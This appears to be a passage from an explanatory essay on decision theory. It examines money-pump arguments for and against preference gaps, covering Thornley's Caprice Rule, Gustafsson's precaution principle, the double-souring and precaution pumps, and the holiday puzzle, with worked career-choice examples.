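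Thornley supports this with a dilemma. An agent with foresight can follow the Caprice Rule and avoid dominated strategies while keeping its preference gaps. A shortsighted agent may miss A+, but it doesn't know that A+ was available, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences.

Thornley shows that completing a shortsighted agent's preferences helps its foresighted designer only if some offers are likelier than others. Suppose the agent will face one of two trees with equal probability. In the first, choosing A means missing A+, and in the second, choosing B means missing B+, a sweetened version of B. If the agent chooses A with probability p, it gets a dominated result with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is. If the first tree has a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.4, making the agent always choose B lowers that probability to 0.4. To lower it further,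 the designer has to give the agent foresight.

Wentworth answered that, besides foresight, the Caprice Rule requires the agent to know which offers will come. When someone offers David and John anchovy, they don't know whether they will later be able to swap it for pepperoni. Thornley responded by treating the first trade as a gamble. In the career example, suppose the agent thinks the second offer has a 50% chance of coming and would certainly accept it. Trading then gives the agent a 50% chance of A+, which is below the 77% at which it would strictly prefer to trade, so it may keep A. If the second offer had a 90% chance of coming, the agent would have to trade.

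But an agent that keeps A misses A+ if the second offer would have come. Even without that offer, trading would have brought B, which the agent doesn't disprefer to A. Thornley nonetheless rejects the requirement that an agent take any gamble that turns out better in some cases and worse in none, because it produces cycles. The agent would have to prefer B to an even gamble between B− and A+, that gamble to A, A to an even gamble between A− and B+, and that gamble to B. For an agent with gaps, these cyclic preferences would be a worse defect than occasionally failing to get A+ under uncertainty, so that failure is weak evidence against the gaps.

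### A ladder of paid upgrades

A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* proposed another pump, in which the agent pays for each upgrade. The agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but has a gap between X and Z. The pump has three steps:

1. The agent chooses between X and Z, both free, and picks Z.
2. It pays a penny to exchange Z for Y.
3. It pays another penny to exchange Y for X.

The agent ends with X but is two cents poorer than if it had picked X at the start. Keeping what it has does not protect an agent that starts with Z, because it refuses a free exchange of Z for X and then pays twice to get X.

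The payments rely on a principle that Gustafsson calls Unidimensional Continuity of Preference. Under this principle, an agent that prefers one option to another must also prefer some souring of the first to the second. So if a penny is too much for an upgrade, the exploiter can charge less. Without the principle, an agent could avoid the pump by refusing to pay anything for an upgrade.

The ladder catches only agents whose strict preferences are intransitive. If strict preference is transitive, an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z, so there is no gap at step 1. The ladder can't catch the agent choosing between law and poetry, because its strict preferences are transitive. If X scores higher than Y on both weightings, and Y scores higher than Z on both, then X scores higher than Z on both. The ladder therefore gives such agents no reason to remove their gaps.

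Thornley replied that even an intransitive agent can escape the ladder if it looks ahead. It will predict that after picking Z it would pay for both upgrades, so at step 1 it is choosing between X and X minus two cents, and it picks X. But Thornley later questioned the assumption that advanced artificial agents will know their future offers, and granted that the ladder seems to work without it.

The reply also assumes that the agent would take every step of the ladder. At step 2, an agent that looks ahead sees that buying Y would lead to X minus two cents. It may have a preference gap between that result and Z, in which case it could stop or continue. The ladder then has the same structure as the single-souring pump, with X as A, Z as B and X minus two cents as A−. So foresight guarantees that the agent avoids the pump only if the agent is sure it would continue.

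For an agent that is sure, the commenter changed the example so that picking X at step 1 costs a penny. The agent still picks X, because it would rather lose one cent than two. If X and Z were both free and no upgrades followed, it would sometimes pick Z. So the agent pays a penny to avoid the offers that follow Z, even though it could refuse all of them.

The commenter thought this was close enough to a dominated strategy to justify keeping transitivity as a requirement. Thornley was also inclined to call the behaviour irrational, but denied that the strategy was dominated. The available results are X minus one cent, Z, Y minus one cent and X minus two cents, and the agent doesn't strictly prefer any of the others to X minus one cent. Another commenter noted that negotiators often pay to give up options. But a negotiator benefits because the other side knows the option is gone, whereas this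 agent pays only to avoid its own later choices.

This case differs from the pump against cyclic preferences in Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's (2020) *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. In both, the agent pays at the first node because of what it expects to choose later, but in their pump it could have kept its original option for free by refusing every offer. In the modified ladder, X is never free, so the agent hasn't given up anything it could have kept for nothing, though its willingness to pay may still cast doubt on its intransitive preferences.

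## The argument that the first trade is irrational

At node 1 of the single-souring tree, an agent that looks ahead can't tell from its preferences whether trading would leave it with B or A−. Gustafsson argues that such an agent must refuse the first trade. It then keeps A, and the single-souring pump fails. This doesn't show that preference gaps are rational, however, because Gustafsson uses the same requirement in a four-node pump that forces the agent into a loss.

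### The precaution principle

Gustafsson calls the requirement Minimal Unidimensional Precaution:

**Precaution principle.** Suppose that X− is a souring of X with X ≻ X−, and that the agent does not prefer Y to X−. If the agent knows that it can either take X now or go on to a choice between X− and Y, it takes X.

If X is a legal career that pays 10, X− is the same career at 9 and Y is a career in poetry, the principle requires the agent to keep X. An agent with a fixed 0.5/0.5 weighting prefers Y to X−, so the principle doesn't apply to it and it may trade. The principle also never requires an agent with transitive strict preferences to pass up a Y that it prefers to X, because such an agent would also prefer Y to X−.

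Gustafsson derives the principle from four premises:

- **Irrationality of Single Sourings.** An agent that knows the tree violates a requirement of rationality if it passes up X and then chooses X−.
- **Rational Decomposition.** If an agent's beliefs and preferences are not irrational, but its sequence of choices violates a requirement of rationality, then at least one of those choices is irrational.
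- **Future-Choice Independence.** Whether an option, belief or preference is irrational at a node does not depend on what the agent will in fact choose later.
- **Separability.** What is rational at a node depends only on what the agent can still reach from it.

Suppose an agent with a preference gap knows the single-souring tree and trades A for B. Assume, for contradiction, that the agent violates no requirement of rationality.

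1. The agent's beliefs and preferences are not irrational. This follows from the assumption.
2. Imagine that the agent goes on to take A−, whether or not it really will. Its beliefs and preferences at the two nodes would be the same, and by Future-Choice Independence they would still not be irrational.
3. Making both trades would violate a requirement of rationality, by the Irrationality of Single Sourings.
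4. At least one of the two trades would therefore be irrational, by Rational Decomposition.
5. The second trade would not be irrational. By separability, only B and A− matter at node 2, and the agent doesn't prefer B to A−.
6. The first trade would therefore be irrational if the agent went on to take A−.
7. By Future-Choice Independence, the first trade is also irrational if the agent goes on to keep B. This contradicts the assumption.

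Steps 2 and 5 use more than the named premises. Step 2 assumes that the agent's earlier beliefs and preferences would have been the same if it had chosen differently at node 2. Gustafsson defends a cautious version of this assumption, which covers only facts about the past that a device could measure without significantly disturbing anything. Step 5 needs the maximality rule as well as separability to allow A− once A is no longer available.

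The proof also assumes that the gap itself isn't irrational. Someone who already rejects gaps could say that the mistake lies in the agent's preferences and not in either trade. A defender of gaps can't say this, so they must either accept that the first trade is irrational or reject a premise. As *There are no coherence theorems* emphasises, the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions that might be false.

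### Whether making both trades is irrational

In the single-souring pump, the Principle of Unexploitability could replace the Irrationality of Single Sourings, because the agent would keep A by refusing both offers. The general precaution principle needs the Irrationality of Single Sourings, which is broader. Suppose an agent starts as a poet. It can switch to law at 10 today, or wait until tomorrow and choose between law at 9 and staying a poet. If it waits and then takes law at 9, it does worse than if it had taken law at 10. But it couldn't have had law at 10 by refusing every offer, because it would have stayed a poet.

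Gustafsson limited the Principle of Unexploitability because of a problem about infinite series of trades. The broader premise doesn't raise this problem, because it covers only trees with two choices, where the agent can easily avoid the loss. But someone who thinks such losses are irrational only when they amount to exploitation could accept the verdict on the single-souring pump and still reject the general principle, which the four-node pump needs.

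Others, including Broome (2001), deny that Sartre's student does anything wrong by ending up on the dangerous route. If they are right, neither of his choices is at fault.

### Whether a sequence can be irrational when no choice in it is

Gustafsson defends Rational Decomposition by questioning how a requirement on whole sequences could guide an agent, who acts at particular moments. If nothing the agent believes, prefers or chooses at any moment is irrational, the requirement never gives the agent a reason to stop. If the requirement instead forbids the choice that would complete the sequence, then that choice is irrational and Rational Decomposition still holds.

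The parallel principle for simultaneous choices has known counterexamples. Suppose an agent can take one, both or neither of two pills at the same time. Taking exactly one is best, taking neither is worse, and taking both is worst. If the agent will in fact take neither, a theory that compares taking each pill with not taking it permits taking the first and permits taking the second, but forbids taking both. Gustafsson notes that such examples don't work when one choice comes after the other. Once the agent has taken one pill, taking the other would make things worse, so the second choice is wrong on its own.

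The single-souring pump is harder to deal with because, even after the first trade, the second doesn't go against the agent's preferences. Rabinowicz (2012), in *Value relations revisited*, uses this kind of case against Rational Decomposition. Each trade agrees with one of the two complete rankings between which the agent is undecided, but neither ranking supports making both trades.

Gustafsson first answered that this agent is myopic. At node 1 it isn't choosing between A and B, so the fact that one ranking places B above A doesn't justify the trade. Rabinowicz then suggested, in correspondence with Gustafsson, that the agent might be wrongly confident that it would choose B at node 2.

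In the numerical example, the agent doesn't need to be confident that it will avoid A− at node 2. Let q be the probability it assigns to taking A− there, and suppose it compares gambles by their expected score on each weighting. Trading scores 4 + 1.4q on the first weighting and 6 − 2.4q on the second, while keeping A scores 6 and 4. On the second weighting (0.6/0.4), trading therefore scores higher whenever q is below 5/6, or about 83%. If the agent expects to toss a fair coin, trading scores 4.7 on the first weighting and 4.8 on the second, which is still higher than the 4 it would get on the second by keeping A.

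Gustafsson replies to the revised case with the original argument that the irrationality of the whole sequence doesn't, at any moment, give the agent guidance against completing it. This reply is only as strong as the view that requirements of rationality must guide particular choices. One might instead treat some requirements as standards for judging what an agent has done overall, much as we can call a set of beliefs inconsistent without saying which belief is at fault. The comparison is imperfect because a person with inconsistent beliefs has them all at once, so there is a moment at which something is wrong, whereas Rabinowicz's agent never reaches such a moment.

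### Why the fault lies at node 1

Someone who accepts that one of the trades must be irrational could still say that it is the second. They could argue for this by forward induction, in which an agent deliberates on the assumption that its past choices were rational. At node 2, the agent would reason that taking A− would make its first trade a choice of A− over A, which would be irrational. Since it assumes that the first trade was rational, it must keep B.

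Game theorists normally apply forward induction to other players, whose past moves can help predict their next ones. Gustafsson points out that at node 2 the agent is making its last choice, so it has nothing left to predict. It can't get A back whatever it does, so giving up A is a sunk cost. The reasoning is also circular, since it treats the first trade as rational because the agent must keep B, and holds that the agent must keep B because the first trade was rational.

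The economist Mark Machina tried to answer the sunk-cost charge in 1989. Gustafsson replies that Machina showed only that earlier choices can affect the value of present options. For example, someone who has spent years writing might find poetry more fulfilling. It doesn't follow that poetry becomes more valuable, or law at 9 less so, merely because the agent could once have kept law at 10.

A wish to avoid regret also doesn't require the agent to refuse A− in the second trade, at node 2. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden argued in 1987 that agents can avoid money pumps by not paying for anything they would regret having turned down when it was free. But according to Gustafsson, an agent that ends with A− should regret the first trade, in which it gave up something it prefers to A−. In the second trade it gave up only B, which it doesn't prefer to A−. The agent knows all this in advance.

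The weightings partly support this answer. The agent ends with law at 9, which scores 5.4 and 3.6. The table shows what it would have had if it had refused one of the trades.

| Refused trade | Final result | Score at 0.4/0.6 | Score at 0.6/0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for B | A | 6 (+0.6) | 4 (+0.4) |
| B for A− | B | 4 (−1.4) | 6 (+2.4) |

Refusing the first trade would have been better on both weightings, but refusing the second would have been better on only one. If regret requires a strict preference for what one gave up, the agent regrets only the first trade. But on the 0.6/0.4 weighting, the second trade was by far the worse mistake, so an agent that takes this weighting seriously may have reason to regret it too.

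### The agent that would have kept B

Future-Choice Independence implies that if the first trade is irrational for agents that go on to trade B away, it is also irrational for agents that keep B. Suppose two agents have the same beliefs and preferences. Both trade law for poetry, and each tosses a coin to decide whether to accept the second offer. One remains a poet and the other ends up in law at 9. It would be odd if the coin tosses made one agent's first trade rational and the other's irrational.

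In 2016, Gustafsson accepted a view that implies that taking A− isn't irrational in itself but makes the earlier trade irrational. The same trade would have been fine if the agent had kept B. The philosopher Ralf Bader suggested much the same in 2019. Gustafsson now rejects this view because he thinks the rationality of a choice should depend on the situation when the agent makes it, and possibly on earlier events, but not on what happens later. This principle, Future-Choice Independence, still allows the agent's beliefs about its later choices to matter, so it is compatible with backward induction, which relies on predictions.

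*Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* argues that the agent that pumps itself is not irrational, partly because it makes the same first choice as an agent that doesn't. Gustafsson agrees that their first trades have the same status, but concludes that both of these trades are irrational.

This is hard to accept in the case of the agent that remains a poet. It swapped one career for another that it doesn't disprefer, and lost nothing on the way. Anyone who is surer that this agent did nothing wrong than that all the premises are true can reject a premise instead of accepting the conclusion. Future-Choice Independence can't settle whether the two agents' first trades are rational, because it implies only that they are equally rational or equally irrational.

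### Precautionary backward induction

Gustafsson also gives a shorter but slightly less conclusive argument for a more general rule. A result of an option is *rationally allowed* if the agent can reach it by choosing that option and then making no irrational choices.

Under **precautionary backward induction**, choosing X over Y is irrational if some rationally allowed result of X is less preferred than some rationally allowed result of Y, and no rationally allowed result of Y is less preferred than any rationally allowed result of X.

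At node 1 of the single-souring tree, keeping A leads only to law at 10, which scores 6 and 4. Trading can lead to poetry, which scores 4 and 6, or to law at 9, which scores 5.4 and 3.6. The agent prefers law at 10 to law at 9, and it doesn't prefer either result of trading to law at 10. Trading is therefore irrational, so the agent keeps A and the exploiter never makes the second offer.

The same rule works in the single-sweetening tree, where the veto rule made the agent miss an improvement. There, trading can lead to B or A+. The agent prefers A+ to A and doesn't prefer A to B, so keeping A is irrational. An agent that follows the rule refuses the first trade when the second offer is A− and accepts it when the second offer is A+.

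Gustafsson defends the rule on the grounds that trading in the single-souring tree has a potential downside but no potential upside. This would be convincing if the agent were indifferent between A and B, since even a small risk of A− could then break the tie. With a gap, it is less clear that trading has no upside. Poetry offers much more fulfilment than law and scores two points higher under the 0.6/0.4 weighting, although this isn't enough for a strict preference.

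The rule also applies however unlikely the loss is. Suppose the agent gives itself a one in a thousand chance of taking A− at node 2. Trading then scores 4.0014 and 5.9976, almost the same as poetry for certain. There is still a gap between this gamble and law at 10, so the agent's preferences over gambles would allow the trade, but precautionary backward induction forbids it. Those preferences would forbid the trade only if the probability of A− were at least 5/6. Rejecting the shorter argument for this reason isn't enough to permit the trade, however, because the seven-step proof doesn't rely on comparing upsides and downsides.

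### An agent that knows how it will break the tie

An agent may be certain how it will choose across a gap. Suppose it knows that it always picks the more fulfilling career when it has no strict preference. It is then sure that it would choose poetry over law at 9, so it seems to be making a simple choice between law at 10 and poetry. Yet the precaution principle requires it to keep law at 10 because of a second offer that it is certain to refuse. Without that offer, the principle would allow it to choose poetry.

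Gustafsson answers that the proof makes no assumptions about what the agent believes it will choose, so its premises are just as plausible when the agent is certain. Gustafsson thinks the objection may seem persuasive because people confuse it with the different objection that it would be *irrational* for the agent to break its tie-breaking rule at node 2. This second objection would block the proof at step 5, but Gustafsson argues that it conflicts with separability.

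The rule clearly conflicts with separability if it binds the agent only because of a plan it made earlier in the tree. If breaking the rule would instead be irrational in any choice between poetry and law, whatever came before, separability might survive. But the agent would then always have to choose as if it preferred poetry, so its preference gap would make no practical difference.

The original objection is harder to dismiss, because Future-Choice Independence allows the rationality of a choice to depend on what the agent believes it will do later. A critic could say that the first trade is rational if the agent has good reason to be certain that it will keep B. If the agent then takes A−, the first trade was still rational given what the agent believed, and by separability the second isn't irrational either. The critic must then either reject Rational Decomposition, as Rabinowicz does,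 or deny that making both trades is irrational when the agent had good reason to expect not to make the second. The latter would mean restricting the Irrationality of Single Sourings to agents that can't rule out taking X−.

### Making the harmless choice later

Even an agent without a tie-breaking rule may have no reason to avoid node 2, since nobody can force it to take A−. It can trade law for poetry and refuse the second offer, ending with something it doesn't disprefer to law. Avoiding node 2 altogether seems excessive when the agent has full control over what it chooses there.

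If this objection means that the agent *must* refuse A− at node 2, it requires rejecting separability, since only the fact that the agent turned down A could make choosing A− irrational there. The drawback is that an option the agent can no longer have would limit what it may choose. For example, two people with the same preferences could face the same choice between poetry and law at 9, and only the one who had given up law at 10 would have to choose poetry.

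If the objection is only that the agent *may* refuse A−, it is compatible with separability but requires rejecting something else. Someone who says that the first trade is fine if the agent goes on to keep B, and irrational otherwise, rejects Future-Choice Independence, because the rationality of the trade then depends on an event that hasn't happened yet. Someone who says that the first trade is fine either way must reject Rational Decomposition or accept that an agent can knowingly end up with A− without any irrationality.

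The agent could also settle both choices at the start. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, argues that money pumps work only against agents that decide separately at each node, even if they consider what they expect to choose later. A "unified" agent chooses a whole path through the tree in a single decision. The paths in the single-souring tree lead to A, B and A−. The maximality rule excludes A− but allows the agent to choose the path on which it becomes a poet and stays one.

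Rabinowicz concludes that money-pump arguments offer only conditional advice: an agent should satisfy the constraints they support if it is going to make its decisions one at a time. Rabinowicz discusses cyclic preferences rather than gaps, but we can likewise read the precaution principle as advice to keep A unless one can settle the second choice in advance. Many agents can't, because commitment may be difficult or impossible and their self-control may not extend far enough into the future. It may be sensible for them to refuse the first trade. Gustafsson needs the stronger conclusion that the first trade is irrational even for an agent that has firmly decided to keep B and will do so.

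## The double-souring pump

An agent that follows the precaution principle escapes the single-souring pump by keeping A. The double-souring pump blocks this escape by adding an offer for agents that refuse the first trade. The agent starts with A, and at node 1 it can keep A or trade it for B. If it trades, it reaches node 2, where it can keep B or trade it for A−, as in the single-souring pump. If it keeps A, it reaches node 3, where it can keep A or trade it for B−, a slightly worse version of B. The agent knows the whole tree in advance.

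In the career example, B− is a life of poetry with fulfilment of 9 instead of 10.

| Node 1 | Second choice | Result | Score at 0.4/0.6 | Score at 0.6/0.4 | Better result on the other branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade A for B | Keep B | B | 4 | 6 | None |
| Trade A for B | Trade B for A− | A− | 5.4 | 3.6 | A |
| Keep A | Keep A | A | 6 | 4 | None |
| Keep A | Trade A for B− | B− | 3.6 | 5.4 | B |

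The first choice is therefore between facing {A−, B} and facing {A, B−}. No other pairing of the four results would work. If one branch had A and A− and the other had B and B−, the agent would take the better version of whichever career it had chosen. If one branch had A and B and the other had A− and B−, the agent would take the first branch and lose nothing. Each soured option must be on the opposite branch from its better version, so that the better version is no longer available when the agent could take the worse one.

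Gustafsson calls this the Dual-Souring Money Pump and traces it to Hammond's *Orderly Decision Theory* (1988). Hammond was replying to Teddy Seidenfeld, who had compared two ways of weakening expected utility theory. Seidenfeld argued that agents who give up independence fall into a kind of incoherence in sequential choice, which they can avoid by instead giving up a complete ordering of their options in a particular way. Hammond opposed both ways of weakening the theory.

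### Why caution does not help

The precaution principle applies only when the agent can immediately and permanently take an option, which it can't do at node 1 of the double-souring tree.

The more general rule, precautionary backward induction, does apply but excludes neither branch, because both carry the same kind of risk. Trading at node 1 might lead to A−, which is worse than A, and keeping A might lead to B−, which is worse than B.

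Expected scores don't settle the first choice either. If the agent will toss a fair coin at its second choice, trading at node 1 has expected scores of 4.7 and 4.8 on the two weightings, while keeping A has expected scores of 4.8 and 4.7. The agent therefore has a preference gap between the branches themselves.

A coin-tossing agent has a one in two chance of ending up with A− or B−, compared with one in four in the single-souring pump, because whatever it does at node 1, its second toss is between a soured option and an unsoured one. Over ten independent runs, it can expect five dominated results, and its chance of avoiding them all is less than one in a thousand. Its expected score is 4.75 on both weightings, compared with 5 if it tossed a coin once and stuck with the career it picked.

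Some agents with these gaps avoid the loss. An agent that always keeps what it has ends with A. An agent that breaks every tie by the same weighting also avoids the loss. If that weighting favours pay, the agent keeps A throughout, and if it favours fulfilment, the agent trades A for B and keeps B. An agent loses only if it follows one weighting at its first choice and the other at its second.

### Testing the symmetry premise

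The pump needs a gap between A− and B at node 2 and another between A and B− at node 3. Weak Insensitivity to Souring guarantees only one of these, so the argument also needs Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity. If the agent had a gap between A− and B but strictly preferred A to every soured version of B, it would certainly keep A at node 3. Its first choice would then be between A and a later choice between A− and B, as in the single-souring tree, and the precaution principle would require it to keep A.

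Gustafsson defends symmetry by arguing that the perplexity behind a gap should work in both directions. Symmetry could fail in the numerical model. Suppose that poetry can get worse only by losing fulfilment, which comes in whole units, and that the agent is comparing law at a pay of 10 with poetry at a fulfilment of 7. Poetry scores 2.8 and 4.2, against 6 and 4 for law, so there is a gap. A pay cut to 9 leaves the gap open. But poetry at a fulfilment of 6 scores only 2.4 and 3.6, so the agent prefers law.

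The failure comes from the size of the units. At a fulfilment of 6.9, poetry would score 2.76 and 4.14, and the gap would remain. For a related principle, Gustafsson replaces the souring with a gamble when goods come in fixed units, and notes that the same adjustment is possible elsewhere. Here the gamble could give the agent a 90% chance of poetry at 7 and a 10% chance of poetry at 6. Its expected fulfilment is 6.9, so the gap remains, but an agent that accepts it has only a 10% chance of a loss.

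Even without gambles, the agent is vulnerable elsewhere. Suppose it starts with law at a pay of 8. If it trades this for poetry at 7, it then chooses between poetry at 7 and law at 7. If it keeps law at 8, it then chooses between law at 8 and poetry at 6. Both second choices are across preference gaps. So to be safe from the pump, the agent needs symmetry to fail for every pair of careers from which an exploiter could build the tree, not just for one pair.

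A deeper difficulty arises when one option, such as never having existed, has no soured version. Without a B−, nobody can build the double-souring tree. Gustafsson sets this example aside because no agent faces a choice about whether it will ever have existed. This saves the premise but narrows the conclusion, since the argument for completeness then does not rule out this gap.

But people do decide whether someone else will exist. A couple may be unable to compare having a child with not having one. In most such cases, the childless outcome does have soured versions, because the couple cares about other things too and could, for example, end up childless with slightly less money. Symmetry would be doubtful only if the deciding agent cared only about how things go for the possible child. Such an agent is conceivable, but most people with preference gaps can't use this exception as a defence.

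### The holiday puzzle

In 2015, the philosopher Brian Hedden introduced a puzzle with the same structure but no trades, which Bradley calls the holiday puzzle in *Pick the sugar*. An agent has a preference gap between a safari and a scuba-diving holiday. It prefers either holiday with $50 of spending money to the same holiday without it, but adding $50 to one holiday doesn't make the agent prefer that holiday to the other.

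Two boxes contain tickets, one for the safari and the other for the scuba holiday. On Monday the agent must put $50 in one of the boxes. On Tuesday it takes one box, remembering where it put the money. It knows all this on Monday.

| Money goes in on Monday | Box taken on Tuesday | Result | Option in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safari box | Safari box | Safari with $50 | A |
| Safari box | Scuba box | Scuba without money | B− |
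| Scuba box | Scuba box | Scuba with $50 | B |
| Scuba box | Safari box | Safari without money | A− |

If all four results were available at once, the agent would choose one of the two with money. When the choice is split over two days, it may not. On Monday it has no reason to favour either box, so suppose it puts the money in the safari box. On Tuesday it must choose between the safari with $50 and the scuba holiday without money. It has no preference between these, so it may take the scuba holiday. It then ends up with $50 less than if it had put the money in the scuba box and made the same choice on Tuesday.

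The agent doesn't start with either holiday, so the rule of keeping what one has doesn't help it choose. It would be protected by a different rule, to take whichever box has the money. On Monday the agent wants its Tuesday self to follow this rule, but by Tuesday its preferences give it no reason to, even though its tastes haven't changed.

To explain the shift, Bradley treats the agent as undecided between several complete rankings of the results. On Monday, every ranking places scuba alone below scuba with money, so ending up with scuba alone would be a mistake on all of them. Once the money is in the safari box, scuba with money is no longer available. Some of the rankings that most favour scuba place scuba alone above the safari with money, so scuba alone, which was second best on Monday, is now the best available result on those rankings.

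### Three claims that cannot all be true

Bradley uses the puzzle to show that three plausible claims conflict:

1. Preferences can be incomplete.
2. If the agent strictly prefers no available option to a given one, it may choose that one. This is the permissive half of the maximality rule.
3. After putting the money in one box on Monday, the agent may not take the other box on Tuesday.

The first claim allows a preference gap between the safari with $50 and scuba without money. When these are the only options left, the agent does not strictly prefer the safari with $50 to scuba, so the second claim permits it to take scuba, but the third claim forbids this.

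The same conflict arises for any incomplete relation that determines what an agent may choose, and Bradley mentions goodness and the strength of reasons as examples. So someone who insists on complete preferences but thinks some goods are incomparable in value still faces a version of the puzzle.

Philosophers disagree about which claim to reject. Few of them were writing about the holiday puzzle itself, and Bradley infers most of their positions from what they said about similar problems.

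| Claim rejected | Who rejects it, on Bradley's reading |
|---|---|
| Preferences can be incomplete | Peterson, Elga |
| An option is permissible if the agent prefers nothing available to it | Bradley, Chang |
| Taking the box without the money is impermissible | Hedden, Doody |

Strictly speaking, Gustafsson also rejects the second claim, holding that choosing either side of a gap is neither rationally permitted nor irrational. But the conflict returns if we replace "may choose" with "would not be irrational to choose". Gustafsson's defence of completeness should be grouped with Peterson and Elga's answer.

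#### Accepting the loss

Hedden thinks that every requirement of rationality concerns a single moment, and that what an agent should do depends only on its present state of mind. On Tuesday nothing in the agent's preferences counts decisively against the scuba holiday, so on his view taking it isn't irrational. Ryan Doody also rejects the third claim.

*Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* supports a similar view by comparing an agent at two times to two people playing a game. One player picks A or B, and the other either keeps that option or switches to a soured version of the one not picked. Both players have a gap between every version of A and every version of B. Neither would ever prefer the result of changing only their own move, so every combination of moves is a Nash equilibrium. Yet some combinations lead to A− or B−, which both players rank below a result they could have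 reached together. The paper also cites the prisoner's dilemma, in which two rational players can predictably end up with a result that is worse for both.

The prisoner's dilemma supports Hedden's answer less than it seems to. Rational players reach a bad joint result there because each gains by defecting, whatever the other does. Nobody in the holiday puzzle has such a reason to switch. The agent can always get a holiday with $50 by taking the box with the money, and it doesn't prefer the other box. Hedden's answer therefore rests mainly on the view that an agent's earlier options don't matter. The analogy with two players strengthens it only for those who already think of an agent's past and future selves as separate people.

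One could reply that taking scuba on Tuesday is permissible but that the two days' choices are irrational as a pair. *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* objects that this leaves open what the agent should do on Tuesday, all things considered. If there is no answer, rationality gives conflicting verdicts and no way to resolve them. If the verdict on the single choice always takes precedence, the verdict on the pair makes no difference to what the agent should do. If the verdict on the pair can take precedence, what the agent should choose now can depend on options it no longer has, contrary to separability.

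#### Blaming Monday's choice

In the single-souring tree, Gustafsson faults the first trade because the agent could have kept A. The first choice in the holiday puzzle is harder to fault, because the agent must put the money in one of two boxes that carry the same risk.

Suppose, though, that an agent always violates a requirement of rationality if it knowingly ends up with a souring of something it could have had by following another plan. Gustafsson's reasoning about the single-souring pump then applies to both of Monday's options. If the agent put the money in the safari box and then took the scuba box, at least one of the choices would be irrational, and by separability it couldn't be Tuesday's, so it would have to be Monday's. By Future-Choice Independence, putting the money in the safari box would then be irrational whatever the agent did next. The same argument applies to the scuba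 box.

But the two options can't both be irrational on Gustafsson's definition, since an act is irrational only if rationality permits not doing it, and not using one box means using the other. Someone who accepts all the argument's other premises must therefore reject its assumption that the agent's preferences are rational, and conclude that the preference gap is irrational.

This would be a quicker argument for completeness than the four-node pump, but Gustafsson doesn't make it, and it needs a broader premise than any he adopts. The Irrationality of Single Sourings covers only agents that could have taken the better option outright at the first node. The Principle of Unexploitability covers only agents that would have kept the better option by refusing every offer. In the career version of the tree, an agent that refuses every offer keeps law, so that principle counts against ending with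 law at 9 but not against ending with poetry at 9.

A foreseen loss seems to matter just as much when preventing it would have taken two choices as when it would have taken one, since the agent controls both choices. But a defender of gaps can reply that if these premises imply that an agent can't even put $50 in a box without acting irrationally, perhaps one of the premises is false. Separability and Future-Choice Independence are the obvious ones to doubt.

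#### Rejecting gaps or the permission to choose across them

Elga starts from separability. If someone offered the agent a choice between scuba without money and the safari with $50, it could take either. It would be strange if the same choice came with a stricter requirement just because the agent had put the money in the safari box the day before, since its present preferences are the same either way. If throwing away $50 is still irrational, the remaining possibility is that the preference gap is irrational. Elga made this argument about agents with imprecise probabilities, which can create gaps in their preferences between bets. Peterson reached a similar conclusion about value from the premise that value guides choice.

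Bradley and Chang accept that there are preference gaps and that an agent may not choose an option if it strictly prefers another available one. But they deny that passing this test always makes an option permissible, because the agent's other choices can count against an option that its preferences don't rule out. For Bradley, the agent made a commitment by putting the money in the safari box, and that commitment counts against the scuba box on Tuesday.

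This answer fits most people's first reaction to the puzzle, that the agent should obviously take the box with the money. But it implies the difference in requirements that Elga finds strange. Which answer is best therefore depends largely on whether one is more confident that the past can't matter in this way or that it is irrational to throw away $50.

### Why an exploiter cannot count on a profit

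Nobody exploits the agent in the holiday puzzle. It starts with no holiday and ends with one, and whoever supplies the boxes only saves $50 if the agent takes the wrong box. In the career version, the agent starts with A and can lose something it had. But as in the single-souring pump, the exploiter may end up only swapping B for A.

As before, let g be the exploiter's gain from a souring, and let c be the exploiter's loss from giving up B for A. For simplicity, suppose that g is the same whichever option is soured.

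| Agent ends with | Exploiter's profit |
|---|---|
| A | 0 |
| B | −c |
| A− | g |
| B− | g − c |

Against a coin-tossing agent, the average profit is (g − c)/2 per run, twice the average for the single-souring pump. Both averages are positive only if g is greater than c. If c is greater than g, the exploiter loses money even when the agent ends up with B−, because the exploiter values B− more than the A it receives.

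An exploiter who values A and B equally has c = 0 and never loses, but makes nothing in half of the runs against a coin-tossing agent. It also makes nothing against an agent that always keeps what it has. The agent's preferences allow it to take a soured option at node 2 or node 3 but never require it to, so the double-souring pump is non-forcing, like the single-souring one.

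## The precaution pump

In the precaution pump, an agent that follows the precaution principle must take a loss. The double-souring pump doesn't require a loss, although it leaves the agent with no safe first choice. Here the agent again starts with A, and an exploiter makes up to four offers, one at a time, stopping if the agent accepts one.

| Node | Offer in exchange for A | Career | Score at 0.4/0.6 | Score at 0.6/0.4 |
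|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− | Law at a pay of 9 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| 2 | A−− | Law at a pay of 8 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| 3 | B | Poetry at a fulfilment of 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | B− | Poetry at a fulfilment of 9 | 3.6 | 5.4 |

An agent that refuses all four offers keeps A, law at a pay of 10, which scores 6 and 4. The agent knows the whole tree in advance. Gustafsson argues that if the agent's preference gaps are rational, it must nevertheless accept the first offer.

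### Working backwards

At node 4, the agent chooses between law at 10 and poetry at 9. Law ranks higher on one weighting and poetry on the other, so neither choice is irrational.

At node 3, the agent can take poetry at 10 (B) or go on to node 4, where it might take poetry at 9 (B−). It doesn't prefer law at 10 (A) to poetry at 9. The precaution principle therefore applies, with B as X, B− as X− and A as Y, and the agent must take B.

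At node 2, the agent predicts that refusing A−− would lead to B, so it is in effect choosing between law at 8 and poetry at 10. It has a preference gap between these too, so neither choice is irrational.

At node 1, the agent can take law at 9 or go on to node 2, where it might take law at 8. It doesn't prefer poetry at 10 to law at 8, so the principle applies again, with A− as X, A−− as X− and B as Y, and the agent must take A−. It ends up with pay of 9, when it could have kept 10 by refusing every offer.

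If the sequence stopped after node 2, the agent would refuse both offers and keep its salary. The last three offers change this. B− makes it risky to refuse B, so the agent would take B at node 3 and can no longer expect to keep A. A−− then makes it risky to refuse A−.

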